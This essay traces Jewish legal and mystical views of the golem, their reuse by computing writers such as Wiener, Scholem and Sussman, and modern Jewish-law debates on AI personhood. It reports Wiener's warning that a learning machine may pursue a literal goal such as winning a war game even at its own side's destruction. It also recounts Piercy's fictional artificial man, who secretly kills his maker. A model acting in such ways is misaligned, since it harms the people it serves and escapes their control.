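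The Talmudist Avraham Yeshayahu Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish, gives a golem no rights as a Jew and, in Grossman's translation, "likely none of the rights of Man". This wording leaves some doubt about whether the golem is human, but none about whether it is Jewish. *Zofnat Pa'aneah*, by his older contemporary Joseph Rosen, takes the most extreme position. Bleich reports that, for Rosen, a golem does not legally count as a living creature.

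### Tzadok's dream

Tzadok (1823–1900) dreamed his whole argument about the golem and wrote it down on waking. He begins with the same doubt as Azulai. Golems keep growing, as Elijah's did, and Zeira may have destroyed Rava's man before the man became dangerous. Tzadok thinks this growth also explains why Hanina and Oshaya made their calf on Fridays, since a calf made earlier in the week would have been too big by the Sabbath.

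He draws from this a general rule that people should make such a being only for a particular need and return it to its dust as soon as they have met that need.

If Zeira acted from fear, the story does not show that the golem wasn't human. Tzadok argues that it was human, and uses Emden's comparison with deaf-mutes against him. On the old view, a person deaf from birth cannot develop his mind because nobody can teach him. Rava's man never had to develop, since Rava made him as an adult. Tzadok therefore assumes that he could reason like other adults, although he could not speak.

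Tzadok explains the silence with a belief about Jewish souls that is unpleasant to read today. He holds that Jews have "a portion of God from above", from which true speech comes, and that non-Jews do not. He compares non-Jews' speech to the chirping of birds and says it comes from impure forces. In his view, Rava's man could not speak in the impure way because Rava formed him in holiness, but he also lacked the soul that gives Jews true speech. Tzadok describes this with a Talmudic phrase for someone who loses out both ways, "bald from here and from there", which comes from a tale about a man whose young wife pulled out his white hairs while his old wife pulled out the black ones.

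Bleich and Grossman interpret Tzadok's conclusion differently. Grossman thinks Tzadok gives the golem the status of a non-Jew. Bleich thinks Tzadok considers it human in every sense, and writes that he "seems to accept" Ashkenazi's suggestion that it is also a Jew because a righteous Jew made it. In Grossman's reading, Tzadok grants that suggestion only for the sake of argument, to show that the golem would still not count towards the quorum of ten. Grossman's reading fits better with Tzadok's claim that the golem lacks the soul unique to Jews.

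On either reading, a golem has no commandments to keep, even if it might be a Jew in name. God gives many of the commandments to Moses with the words "Speak to the children of Israel", and Tzadok holds that these words are not addressed to a golem, which has no soul to receive reward or punishment in the next world.

His advice about unmaking golems is hard to reconcile with this. If Rava's man was human and could reason, turning him back into dust once he had finished his errand looks like killing a man. Tzadok would need something like Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis to explain why it is not murder.

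### Leiner's perfect man

Leiner discusses the golem in a work on ritual purity. Contact with a human corpse makes a person impure, and he asks whether contact with a golem's corpse would do the same.

He answers that the result depends on the maker. From Rava's remark that only sin limits what people can create, he infers that a sinless maker could produce "a perfect, genuine man, no different from the man that God created". His examples are four people, including Moses's father Amram, who according to the Talmud died only because the serpent in Eden had brought death on everybody, not for their own sins. Rava was a great man but had not yet reached that level, so his creature was incomplete.

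The sign was that Rava's man could not speak. Leiner still counts mute people as human. He cites a Talmudic remark that a mute person's mouth hurts him, meaning that the person has the power of speech but something prevents him from using it. Rava's man never had that power, so Leiner concludes that he was only a beast in human form and that Zeira was allowed to kill him.

But Leiner says that if a made man were fully sentient, the law would regard him as human for impurity, the quorum for prayer, "and for all matters". He accepts the argument, which Ashkenazi had raised and dropped, that the works of the righteous are their offspring. Isaac of Acre had also thought that a maker of high enough rank could produce a man who spoke and reasoned, but Leiner draws a legal conclusion from this possibility.

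Leiner considers the man Rava created a beast, while Tzadok considers him a human being with a sound mind. Yet Leiner allows for a better golem who would be a full Jew, and Tzadok does not.

### What the views would mean for Israel

None of these rabbis asked whether golems could carry on the Jewish people. Their answers about a single golem and a single quorum have implications for that question, but these have to be inferred.

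If Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis is correct, someone could wipe out a whole people of made beings without committing murder. It is hard to see such a people as the nation that God promised Jeremiah would never cease. If made women could bear children, those children might have a stronger claim to count as human, since they would form in a womb. But the verse refers to a man within a man, so the mother would already have to be human, which is the point in dispute.

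On the views of Abraham Azulai and Cordovero, golems could no more continue Israel than its cattle could. Israel would end with the last Jew born of a woman, and any golems would be among the things he left behind. Emden's view has the same implication, unless he meant only that the man Rava created failed to understand. Karelitz excludes golems from Israel and probably from humanity as well, so on his view they could hardly continue either.

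Eidels leaves more room for a golem to count as human if it has a soul, but he says nothing to suggest that it would be a Jew. If it were human and not Jewish, it would presumably be a Noahide. To become a Jew, it would have to convert like anyone else, and it would be able to answer the judges' questions.

Even on the most generous reading of Tzadok, golems could not continue the Jewish people. The law might call them Jews, but they couldn't make up a quorum, however many there were, and they would have no Sabbath to keep. Saadia Gaon said that Israel is a nation only by virtue of its laws, which would exclude them. They might have a better claim to continue humanity, since Tzadok thinks that the man Rava created was human and could reason. But Tzadok's rule is to unmake each golem when its task is over, so a population that followed it would never reach a second generation.

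In Leiner's view, a golem could in principle count as a Jew. Ten sufficiently perfect golems could say the Kaddish together, perhaps for the people who had made them. This adds a third way of becoming a Jew to the two that traditional law recognizes, birth to a Jewish mother and conversion. Because the passage comes from a respected authority and not from a legend, it counts against the view that Jewish sources rule out an artificial successor to Israel.

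Leiner's opinion is a minority one, though, so it would be a mistake to rest much on it. *Golem Mythical Creature or Historical Fact*, an article from the Hasidic movement Chabad, says the consensus is that man-made men are "subhuman at best". Manning reports that most later authorities agree that a golem does not count towards the ten.

Leiner also does not say whether his perfect man could have children, or what status they would have. Jewish status passes through the mother, so a made man could not pass his to his children. A made woman might pass hers on if she could give birth, but the anonymous Kabbalist who compared childless men to golems would have denied that she could.

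Leiner's only requirement for the maker is freedom from sin, so technical skill is not needed. The maker would also have to be a Jew for the golem to be a Jew's offspring, so such golems could join an existing people of Israel but could not revive one that had died out. Leiner did not expect to see such a golem soon. He explains that Rava had not reached the necessary level and asks, "who do we have greater than Rava?"

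## What did writers on computing take from the golem in the twentieth century?

Leiner thought that only a maker free of sin could produce a complete man, and he knew of no such person. By the 1960s, engineers had built machines that played board games and improved with practice, and several writers compared these machines with the golem. Most of them meant the clay servant of the Prague legend, whose creation storytellers attributed to Judah Loew long after his death.

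### Wiener's learning machines

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living beings. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he discusses three points where he thinks cybernetics touches religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the division of work between people and machines. He hopes these will clarify religious questions a little, and admits that he has to force the religious material into his own framework.

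Wiener's first subject is learning. He defines a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones and adjusts its method to score better by some standard. His example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. Such a program scores each legal move on features such as the number of pieces it has, how freely they can move and how many squares they command, then plays the move with the highest score. Later it goes back over its past games, identifies which positions led to wins, and changes the weight it gives each feature, say from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. As a result, a trick that has worked for an opponent may stop working.

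After a day or so of practice, Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently. He was no expert, and with some instruction he learned to win again. Wiener still thinks the episode matters for theology. In the Book of Job and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom Jews and Christians regard as one of God's creatures. If God is all-powerful, the contest is a sham. Samuel's defeats show that a maker can lose a real game to something he has made.

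The comparison helps only a reader who accepts a limited God. Wiener does, because he takes "omnipotence" to be a reverent term for very great power. Samuel's program also does not refute the historical Judah Loew's argument that Rava could not create his own equal, since it matched Samuel only at checkers.

Wiener also argues that such machines can learn only activities with a clear test of success, such as checkers, and that most of life has no such test. He compares activities without a clear test to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

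### A machine that copies itself

In Genesis, God makes man in his own image, and Adam begets a son in his. Wiener asks whether a machine can also make something in its own image. He distinguishes two kinds of image. A statue only looks like its model, while a printed circuit does the same job as the wiring it copies, though it may look nothing like it. Wiener calls the second kind an operative image and considers it the deeper likeness, because it can replace the original. He defines a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, so copying a machine means copying what it would do with any message.

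Since nobody can test a machine with every possible message, Wiener proposes feeding it random electrical noise, which arises because the electrons in a current arrive at irregular intervals. Any message has some small chance of appearing in the noise, to any desired accuracy. The statistics of the machine's response to noise therefore determine its response to any other message.

The copying works like this:

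1. Engineers build a set of simple devices whose workings they know. By mixing the outputs of these devices in the right proportions, they can imitate any stable machine as closely as they like.
2. They connect one noise source both to the machine they want to copy, which Wiener calls a black box, and to one of the known devices, a white box.
3. A circuit multiplies the two outputs together and averages the result over time.
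4. That average is the proportion in which the device belongs in the mixture, and the apparatus uses it to set a dial that controls the device's share.
5. Once the apparatus has done this for every device, the combined white box behaves like the black box.

The fourth step depends on how the engineers choose the devices. Suppose the black box's output is *B* = *c*₁*W*₁ + *c*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is the output of one device and each *c* is its proportion. The engineers choose devices for which the average of *W*₁ × *W*₁ is 1 and the average of *W*₁ times any other output is 0. When the circuit averages *B* × *W*₁, every term except the first disappears, which leaves *c*₁. The average should cover all possible runs of noise, but by a theorem, one long run gives the same answer with probability 1, so the engineers can use that instead.

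Wiener calls this an existence proof, meaning that it shows one way a machine could reproduce itself. He says it is not the only way or the way living things reproduce, and even less a complete model of divine creation. But he thinks it allows for evolution. The dials are never set perfectly, so copies vary, and since a copy can serve as the original for the next one, later copies inherit the variations.

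Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that reproduction in machines and in living things was entirely different, because machines are made of iron and brass, whose fine structure doesn't matter, while living matter copies itself molecule by molecule. Wiener accepts that the details differ, but replies that in both cases something with a definite pattern causes material that could have taken many forms to take that one.

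The reply is reasonable, but the materials differ more than he allows. A gene works on a mixture of simpler chemicals, while the black box needs a white box that engineers have already designed and built. The black box passes on a way of behaving to this existing machine, which seems closer to teaching a pupil than to having a child. Rabbi Jonathan credited a teacher of Torah as though he had begotten his pupils, but he didn't say that such a teacher had fulfilled the commandment to procreate.

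Wiener mentions that commandment. He thinks it suited an age in which many infants died and medicine could do little about it, but that by the 1960s overpopulation was "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind". The rabbis who set the number of children at two had not tied it to the death rate, although Rabbi Yohanan did hold that a father whose children had died still had the duty. Wiener did not suggest that machines should make up for fewer births. He was just as alarmed by some doctors he met who hoped to abolish old age, because he thought people so indebted to the men of the past would be unprepared for the problems of the future. He saw the replacement of each generation by the next as part of how humanity continues.

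### Wishes granted to the letter

The golem barely figures in Wiener's book, as The New Atlantis points out. Outside the title, Wiener mentions it twice. On the last page he calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". Earlier he says that two centuries ago the Inquisition would have condemned anyone who claimed to make machines that learn or multiply, unless he had won over a great patron, as Loew had persuaded the Emperor Rudolf. Wiener treats this legend about Loew as fact. He adds that an inventor can now practise black magic in complete safety if he convinces a computer company that it will be useful, which presumably explains the "Inc." in the title.

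Wiener uses "sorcery" to mean the use of great powers for base purposes. One kind of sorcerer, whom he calls the gadget worshiper, is impatient with human subordinates because they are unreliable, and is delighted that a machine can do their work without talking back. He may also want to shift the blame for his decisions onto a device that seems objective. In 1847 Leopold Weisel had praised Loew's golem for much the same qualities, including that it didn't answer back when scolded.

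Wiener's warning to this man comes from a horror story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards a visitor from the factory where his son works tells him that the son has died in an accident, and offers £200 as consolation. Wiener concludes that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and carries out the words of a wish even when the wisher wanted something else. He expects learning machines to be just as literal. If an army programs a machine to win a war game, the machine will pursue victory even if its own side perishes, unless the definition of victory includes that side's survival. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with letting such machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

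People often ask for the wrong thing, but they usually notice in time to change course, because they compare what they are getting with what they wanted. Wiener thinks the danger is greatest when nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Speed makes this worse, he argues in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), because people may not understand how a fast machine did a task until long after it is done, when their criticism is useless. He also has limited faith in safety devices, because an engineer can only design one against a danger that somebody has already recognized.

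His third subject, the division of work, is partly an answer to this. Machines are faster and more exact, while people are better at handling vague ideas, such as what makes a good poem. In translation, he would have a machine propose several versions of a sentence, and an expert linguist would choose among them and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in diagnosis, and thought that a machine that completed diagnoses alone would sooner or later kill many patients.

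Wiener treats the golem as a servant that is dangerous because it obeys. Obedience is rarely the danger in the older stories. The golem of Chelm grew too big, and Loew's ran wild because he forgot to take out the holy name. The man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made warned them that they were doing wrong, whereas the slave of Wiener's sorcerer will never reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". The closest Jewish precedent may be the golem in Yudl Rosenberg's book of 1909, which The New Atlantis describes as reasonable in a literal-minded way. Wiener didn't use it, preferring Jacobs, Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and the *Arabian Nights*.

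### Scholem names a computer

A year later, Gershom Scholem made a more thorough comparison, as a joke, to mark the arrival of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel. The institute's first computer, the WEIZAC, made its first calculations in 1955 and began to fail in 1959. A team under the mathematician Chaim Pekeris completed its replacement in 1963. JTA reported that the new machine cost $800,000 and worked to 19 decimal places, against 13 for the Illinois computer on which the team had modelled it. It could plot ocean tides and currents but could not forecast the next day's weather, so Pekeris planned a "Super Golem" to do that.

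According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem wrote to Pekeris and suggested the name Golem Aleph, after the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem explain the name at the dedication, which he did on 17 June 1965. The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* dates the speech to 1969, but the library's date is more specific and The New Atlantis also gives 1965. The later date may be partly due to the German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, which Scholem published in 1970.

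Scholem began by comparing the golem, brought to life through combinations of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, with the computer, which needs only two symbols, 0 and 1. "I daresay the old Kabbalists would have been glad to learn of this simplification", he said. He also compared their sources of energy, the name of God for the golem and electricity for the computer.

He then turned to their differences. The golem had a human shape, while the computer had no outward beauty, and Scholem hoped to find out what inner, spiritual beauties it had. The golem grew, but computers would shrink as engineers improved them. He doubted that the Prague golem could correct its own mistakes, whereas the computer seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the modern Kabbalists on doing better than the old ones.

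The comparison about energy applies to any electrical machine. The one about letters is better, but in *Sefer Yetzirah* letters make things, so that rearranging the word for "delight" produces "plague", whereas in a computer 0 and 1 stand for whatever the programmer decides, and calculating the tides doesn't change the ocean. The remark about learning departs most from tradition, because no golem in the older stories gets better at its work.

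Scholem also knew that he was using a late version of the legend. The medieval mystics he had studied did not make a golem to keep it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the purpose of making creatures in the legends behind their ritual was "purely symbolic and contemplative". Those mystics were not supposed to want a creature that did useful work, as a computer does when it draws up tide tables.

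At the end of the speech Scholem complained that the institute had never given him the money for a department of experimental demonology and magic. He resigned himself to mathematics and told the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". According to his descendants, Elijah of Chelm had feared that his own golem would destroy the world. For Scholem, then, the computer is a servant that might become dangerous. He casts the engineers as heirs to the Kabbalists, but he doesn't suggest that the computer could take anybody's place.

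Other Jewish writers took the comparison more seriously. Azriel Rosenfeld, a computer scientist and rabbi, wrote a legal essay about robots in 1966. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, quotes the novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, who said in 1984 that "we are living in an epoch of golem-making" because people could now give machines qualities that God had given the human brain. Vudka suggests that speech in the Talmud's story works somewhat like the Turing test, in which a machine tries to use language as a person would. The man Rava created fails when he doesn't answer Zeira. However, the Talmud does not say that an answer would have made him a person.

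### The Maharal's descendants at MIT

*Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence, describes a family tradition among researchers at MIT that they were descended from Judah Loew, the Maharal. The sociologist Sherry Turkle told the story in a footnote to *The Second Self* (1984). Morgan Tamplin copied out the footnote for an academic mailing list in *Robots and Golems* (1990). Turkle writes that Gerald Sussman, Joel Moses and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, grew up with the tradition. Moses told her that other American scientists, including John von Neumann and Wiener, had also thought of themselves as Loew's descendants.

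Tamplin asked whether anyone had substantiated these claims, or whether computer science was "appropriating" a mythology. The other two messages in that day's digest discuss which rabbi was supposed to have made the golem, and neither answers him. For von Neumann and Wiener, the only evidence of descent is what Moses had heard. Even so, the claim isn't far-fetched, because Loew died in 1609 and anyone of his time who has living descendants probably has a great many. Scholem's research undermines the other half of the tradition, that this ancestor had made a golem.

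Sussman dedicated his 1973 doctoral thesis to Loew, the Maharal of Prague, "who noticed that 'And God created man in His own image' is recursive". *Did the Maharal of Prague claim this verse was recursive* (amflare, 2018) transcribes the dedication from an image of the page. A recursive procedure uses itself as one of its own steps. If God's image includes the power to create, then man, made in that image, can make something in his own image, which might do the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later repeated the remark in a footnote, attributing the observation to Loew.

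No one who replied to amflare could find it in Loew's writings, and one noted that the word "recursion" in this sense dates from the twentieth century. The dedication is best read as Sussman's joke about the golem. Loew's own comment on Rava suggests nearly the opposite, since a maker can't produce his own equal. Something is lost each time, and for Loew the process stopped with a man who couldn't speak.

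The thesis itself, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, describes HACKER, a program that writes programs. HACKER keeps a library of procedures, each labelled with the type of problem it solves. When none fits a new problem, HACKER writes another from its general knowledge of the subject and of programming, and may make it more general and add it to the library. In his *Progress Report* (1973), Sussman calls the idea of building a programmer seductive for its promise of "massive bootstrapping", but declines to pursue it there. In the dedication, what man makes is closest to a child, because it comes after God and man in a single line of creators. At MIT, however, Loew's tradition passed to his supposed descendants by ordinary birth.

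### Lem's golem falls silent

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), who came from a Jewish family in Lwów, borrowed little from the golem except its name. His *Golem XIV* (1981), part of which had appeared in 1973, consists mostly of lectures by a computer, with commentary by fictional scientists. In the book, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent machines to plan its strategy. The fourteenth loses interest in war, turns to philosophy, and lectures at MIT.

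Golem XIV tells its audience that evolution did not aim at producing them, and that living bodies, however clever, are a means of copying the genetic code. It says that people who want to think as the machine does will have to give up their natural form. The machine plans to go on to levels of intelligence that nobody in the room can follow. Eventually it stops speaking, and the scientists can only guess why.

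Lem reverses the Talmud's story. Rava's man is silent because he is less than human, and Golem XIV goes silent because it has become much more. Like the golem of Chelm, it grows, but in mind, and it has no letter on its forehead that anyone could rub out. It begins as a servant and surpasses its makers without harming them or wanting their place, so it is an odd sort of successor. In its lecture, where Israel has no part, it leaves the earth's future to its inhabitants and only warns them that they may decide to change themselves into something else. Jonas, who asked for the permanence of "genuine human life", would have found that prospect the more alarming half of the lecture.

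### Piercy's tenth man

Marge Piercy, an American Jewish poet and novelist, puts the golem back among Jews in *He, She and It* (1991). The novel is set in the mid-twenty-first century in Tikva, a free Jewish town on the coast of New England, in a world largely controlled by corporations. A scientist, Avram, secretly builds an artificial man, Yod, to defend the town. Yod is Avram's tenth attempt and is named after the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet, which also stands for the number ten. Ten is also the size of a minyan, the quorum that Tzvi Ashkenazi asked about.

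Malkah, an old woman who helped program Yod, tells him the story of Joseph, the golem Loew makes to protect the Jews of Prague. Her granddaughter Shira teaches Yod how to behave among people and falls in love with him. He considers himself a person and wants the town to agree, and its people have to decide whether he is one of them or Avram's property.

Piercy took her golem from Rosenberg, who invented the protector and much of his career. Unlike Rosenberg's golem, her Joseph can talk and doesn't want to die when his work is over. In the older stories, only the makers and jurists discuss what a golem is. Ashkenazi thought that Zeira would have spared Rava's man if the man could have been of use as the tenth at prayers. Yod is extremely useful, but this protects him no better than it protects Joseph, because Avram values him as a weapon. Tzadok held that people should make such a being for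 a particular need and unmake it afterwards. That rule looks much worse when the being has a lover and opinions of his own.

Avram sends Yod on a mission in which he must destroy himself. Yod obeys, but he also sets an explosion in the laboratory for the same time, which kills Avram and destroys the means of making another like him. Yod wants to be the last of his kind because he believes nobody should build a weapon that has a mind. The man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made wanted the same, but because he feared that people would desert God. Piercy's made man is a servant and a danger, and he very nearly becomes a member of the community, which no golem in the legends did. He is not its successor, though, and the future of Tikva lies with children like Shira's small son, whom Yod helps her recover from his father.

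Shira still has the records needed to rebuild Yod. She is tempted to do it, then realizes that she would be making a man to order for her own use, and destroys the records.

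## Could a robot or an AI system be a person or a Jew in Jewish law?

In Piercy's novel, the people of Tikva have to decide whether Yod is one of them or Avram's property. Azriel Rosenfeld had looked for an answer in the legal sources twenty-five years earlier, in *Religion and the Robot* (1966), which he wrote for an Orthodox journal. He was an ordained rabbi who did computer science research at the University of Maryland.

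Rosenfeld did not believe the computers of his day could think. They could play a good game of checkers and hold a simple conversation on a few subjects, and he admitted that enthusiasts had oversold them. But he saw no reason an intelligent computer would be impossible, and he wanted rabbis to discuss the possibility before anyone had to act. He quoted a Talmudic maxim that in matters of Torah law one raises objections first and acts afterwards.

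Rosenfeld defined intelligence by the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator converses by teletype with a computer that pretends to be human. The computer is intelligent if he can't detect the deception, however long and ingeniously he tries. Rosenfeld called such a computer a robot. He expected a robot to demand union hours and the vote, and to claim that it had an immortal soul. Scientists could not refute the claim, because they have no way to detect a soul. Rosenfeld wondered whether a rabbi could refute it, and what a rabbi should say if the robot asked to convert to Judaism.

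### Parents, form and intelligence

Rosenfeld considers three things that might make a creature human in Jewish law: human parents, human form and intelligence. He tests each against legal cases.

The Mishnah (Niddah 3:1) discusses a woman who gives birth to something that looks like an animal or a bird. Rabbi Meir treats her as ritually impure, as after any birth, but the sages reply that "anything lacking human form is not a child". In the early nineteenth century someone suggested to Eleazar Fleckeles, a rabbi in Prague, that this allowed people to let a baby boy with a badly deformed face die. Fleckeles replied that the sages had been talking only about the mother's purity, and that causing the child's death, even indirectly, would be murder. Rosenfeld concludes that a human mother's child does not need human form to be a person. Human form is not enough to make something a person either,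 since a statue has it.

Intelligence is not a requirement either. Jacob Hagiz, a seventeenth-century jurist, doubted whether killing a deaf-mute or a person with a severe mental disability was murder. He suggested that people call them human only because of their shape, as someone might mistake an ape for a man, and he left the matter for further study. The *Mishnah Berurah* finds his doubt hard to understand, since one must break the Sabbath to save such a person's life and killing him is a capital crime. So anyone with human parents is human, regardless of appearance or intelligence.

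The harder question is whether anything without human parents can be human, and rabbinic discussions of wild creatures give little support for thinking so. The Mishnah mentions a "man of the field" whose corpse, according to Rabbi Yosi, conveys impurity as a human corpse does. Maimonides adds that it makes sounds like human speech that nobody can understand. Yet commentators explain how to hunt and kill it, and none of them suggests that this might be murder. Rashi read a passage about dolphins, which he took to be mermen, as teaching that they can interbreed with human beings, but nobody seems to have asked what the offspring would be.

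Rosenfeld then turns to the golem. Zeira destroyed the man Rava made, so that man was not human. Commentators disagreed about whether Rava had used *Sefer Yetzirah*, magic or natural science, so the method seems to make no difference, and a robot should not count as human either. But Rosenfeld notes that Tzvi Ashkenazi, who asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, could have settled the question by saying that it has no human parents, and he didn't. Jacob Emden, Chaim Joseph David Azulai and others looked for more reasons to exclude it, and they did not mention its parents either. Nearly all of them said that it had no intelligence. Rosenfeld infers that an intelligent golem, which could have answered Zeira, "might well have been regarded as human".

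This is an argument from silence, but Ashkenazi did read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only someone who formed in a mother's womb. Rosenfeld takes him to mean that a golem's killer might escape the death penalty, whereas Ashkenazi wrote that killing a golem does not violate the prohibition of bloodshed at all. The lack of a mother evidently mattered a good deal to him. Rosenfeld's inference works better for Emden, whose main objection was that the golem understood nothing.

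Rosenfeld also asked whether anyone could make an intelligent golem. Samuel Eidels said that Rava could not create the power of speech, and people often take this to mean that nobody could. Meir Abulafia, a Spanish commentator of the early thirteenth century, wrote only that Rava "was not aided from above" to do so, so God might still help somebody else. Rosenfeld advised waiting to see what artificial intelligence researchers could achieve. In *Human Identity* (1977) he was still asking whether an intelligent animal, golem or computer would be human.

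### What a conversation can show

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since run a version of his test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They ran two randomised, preregistered experiments with separate groups of participants. Each judge exchanged messages with another participant and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the model was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa 3.1, given the same instruction, 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

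The figures for two comparison programs were much lower: judges picked GPT-4o over a living person as the human in 21 per cent of its conversations, and ELIZA in 23 per cent. ELIZA dates from the 1960s, when Rosenfeld was writing, and works largely by turning a person's statements back into questions.

GPT-4.5 did not pass the test as Rosenfeld defined it, because it was tested for five minutes and he specified "no matter how long". But even a machine that fooled everyone for a year would raise a difficulty for the jurists. Rashi says that "intelligence and speech" distinguish human beings from animals. Rosenfeld treats speech as a sign of intelligence and intelligence as a sign of a soul, though he remarks that a parrot can speak and has no soul. Emden and Eidels reasoned from the absence of speech to the absence of something higher. If everyone with a human soul has the power of speech,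 then a creature that lacks the power has no such soul, but it does not follow that everything that talks has one.

The experiment also raises a problem for relying on Zeira's method. Whenever a judge picked GPT-4.5 as the human, he also decided that a real person was the machine, and nobody would conclude that the person had no soul.

Mois Navon, a philosopher who spent his career designing computer systems, points out in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025) that Zeira can't have relied on speech alone, because killing a mute person is murder. He suggests that Zeira either had some supernatural way of perceiving the potential for speech or already knew what the man was and was only making sure. A modern court can't use either method. Navon reports that many scholars now think no test can conclusively show whether a machine is conscious.

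### A person who is not human

Before machines could talk as well as they do now, cloning had led rabbis to ask what makes someone human. In the early 2000s, John Loike and Moshe Tendler, who both taught biology, proposed that a being is human if it meets any one of three criteria: it formed within or came from a human being, it has moral intelligence, or it can have offspring with a human being.

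Perlow's *Defining the Human Species* traces the criterion of moral intelligence, as distinct from a high IQ, to Rashi's comment on Genesis 3:22, where Adam has learned to tell good from evil. The criterion about offspring relies on an assumption in Sanhedrin that only human beings can breed with human beings. By that criterion, the dolphins that Rashi describes as able to breed with humans would have been human, but nobody has ever ruled that they were.

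A robot has no human cells and can't have children with anybody, so its case depends entirely on moral intelligence. Perlow, writing about apes with transplanted human brain cells, seems uncomfortable letting that criterion decide alone. She accepts that one criterion is enough, but adds that an intelligent ape would still be an ape, because only human beings have the *neshamah*, the higher soul. If that is right, moral intelligence counts only in a creature that is human on other grounds, so it would not make a robot a person.

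Navon avoids this problem by separating persons from humans. A human being has a human soul and a human body, while a person needs only the soul. Birth from a human being is evidence of both, but moral intelligence is evidence only of the soul, so a machine that had it would be a person of another species. Navon compares this with the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself. Navon argues that the traditional explanations of the image of God, including reason, free will, creativity and dominion, all describe faculties of the soul. He takes "human-level consciousness" to be the modern name for what the tradition calls a soul.

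Most of his argument depends on that last step, which is open to question. In a passage that Navon quotes, Maimonides also uses the word "soul" for the part of a person that remains after death, which a theory of consciousness need not include. Moses Cordovero thought it preposterous that a maker could bring down a soul into his creature. Cordovero could have accepted that a machine was conscious and still denied that it had a soul, but Navon's definition makes that a contradiction.

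Navon also has to answer the jurists who cared how a being came to exist. Ashkenazi required a person to have a mother, and Joseph Rosen denied human status to a being that someone had made miraculously. Navon relies on J. David Bleich's conjecture that they meant only creatures without reason, and would have accepted one that could think. This is hard to believe of Ashkenazi, since his argument from Genesis concerns where a man forms, not his mind. Navon has better support from Asher Weiss, who wrote in a discussion of synthetic meat that one should judge a thing by what it is, "its method of creation being entirely irrelevant".

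Navon thinks today's machines are mindless, but he expects that people will one day be unsure whether a machine has human-level consciousness. He then applies the rule that one resolves a doubt about Torah law strictly. Destroying a person is murder, so in his view, if the doubt is reasonable, people must treat the machine as a full person.

The rule would probably give the machine less than that. Rosenfeld cites a medieval ruling that a woman who bears a child with an animal's face is still impure, because "we are not experts on forms". He notes that this reasoning lets people treat the child as human only where that is the stricter course. By the same logic, nobody could destroy a machine whose status was in doubt, but nobody could count it as the tenth for prayer either, since the strict course there is to wait for another Jew. The rule would be harder to apply if the machine broke down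 on the Sabbath, because strictness about preserving life would require an engineer to repair it, while strictness about the Sabbath would forbid the repair.

### The Conservative ruling

In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) considers whether one could treat an artificial agent as a person or as a Jew. The Conservative movement's law committee approved his responsum on 19 June 2019 by eighteen votes to none. Nevins rules that a robot may fetch a prayer book or a palm branch for someone who can't move, but that a person who has the duty must perform the ritual. Machines may follow commands, he writes, "but they do not become humans, much less *b'nei brit*", members of the covenant.

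Nevins is wary of defining personhood by any single ability, because some people will always lack it. He finds it "reductive" to define a person as anyone born to a person. He considers describing persons as those who treat themselves and others responsibly and reciprocally. Some people cannot do this, but they still belong to the class of those who can. Machines, he says, "currently have no sense of self" and no experience of obligation, concern or guilt. He quotes the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel, who described being human as the ability to care about other human beings, and adds that engineers can manufacture intelligence but not a soul.

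If engineers built a machine that felt guilt and kept its promises, Nevins could no longer argue from what machines currently lack, but he could still argue from the soul. His ruling isn't limited to current machines, so it seems to depend on the argument about the soul. The argument about classes could also be used against such a machine. If a person in a coma is a person because of the class he belongs to, someone might say that a responsible machine is still a thing because other machines are things. Nevins doesn't draw that conclusion, and it would be a poor reason to mistreat a machine that could object.

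He comes a little closer to treating a machine as a person when he discusses the Sabbath. He compares asking a smart machine to do forbidden work with asking a non-Jew to do it, and he generally forbids asking the machine under rabbinic law, with exceptions for illness, human dignity and the needs of a commandment. But his reason is the effect on the Jew's day of rest, so the comparison gives the machine no status of its own.

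Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli Orthodox ethicist, went further in 2017. In Grossman's translation, he wrote that the "accepted faith-based position" is that people will never create an artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence. Engineers could prove this forecast wrong. Cherlow also said that intelligence is only a portion of human nature, a claim that a more intelligent machine would not disprove.

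### Property with a mind

Israeli officials have had to decide the narrower question of whether an AI system can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an inventor, built a system called DABUS and applied for patents in its name on devices including a food container that robots can grip. Rosen's *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* reports that the director of the Israeli Patent Office asked the Justice Ministry's Jewish law division for an opinion. Michael Vigoda, who headed the division, compared the system with the fruit, pigeons, honey, fish and servants discussed in Jewish sources. He concluded that the person who creates an AI is the progenitor and owner of any invention attributed to it, because a human being wrote its code and defined its mission. The Patent Office refused the application.

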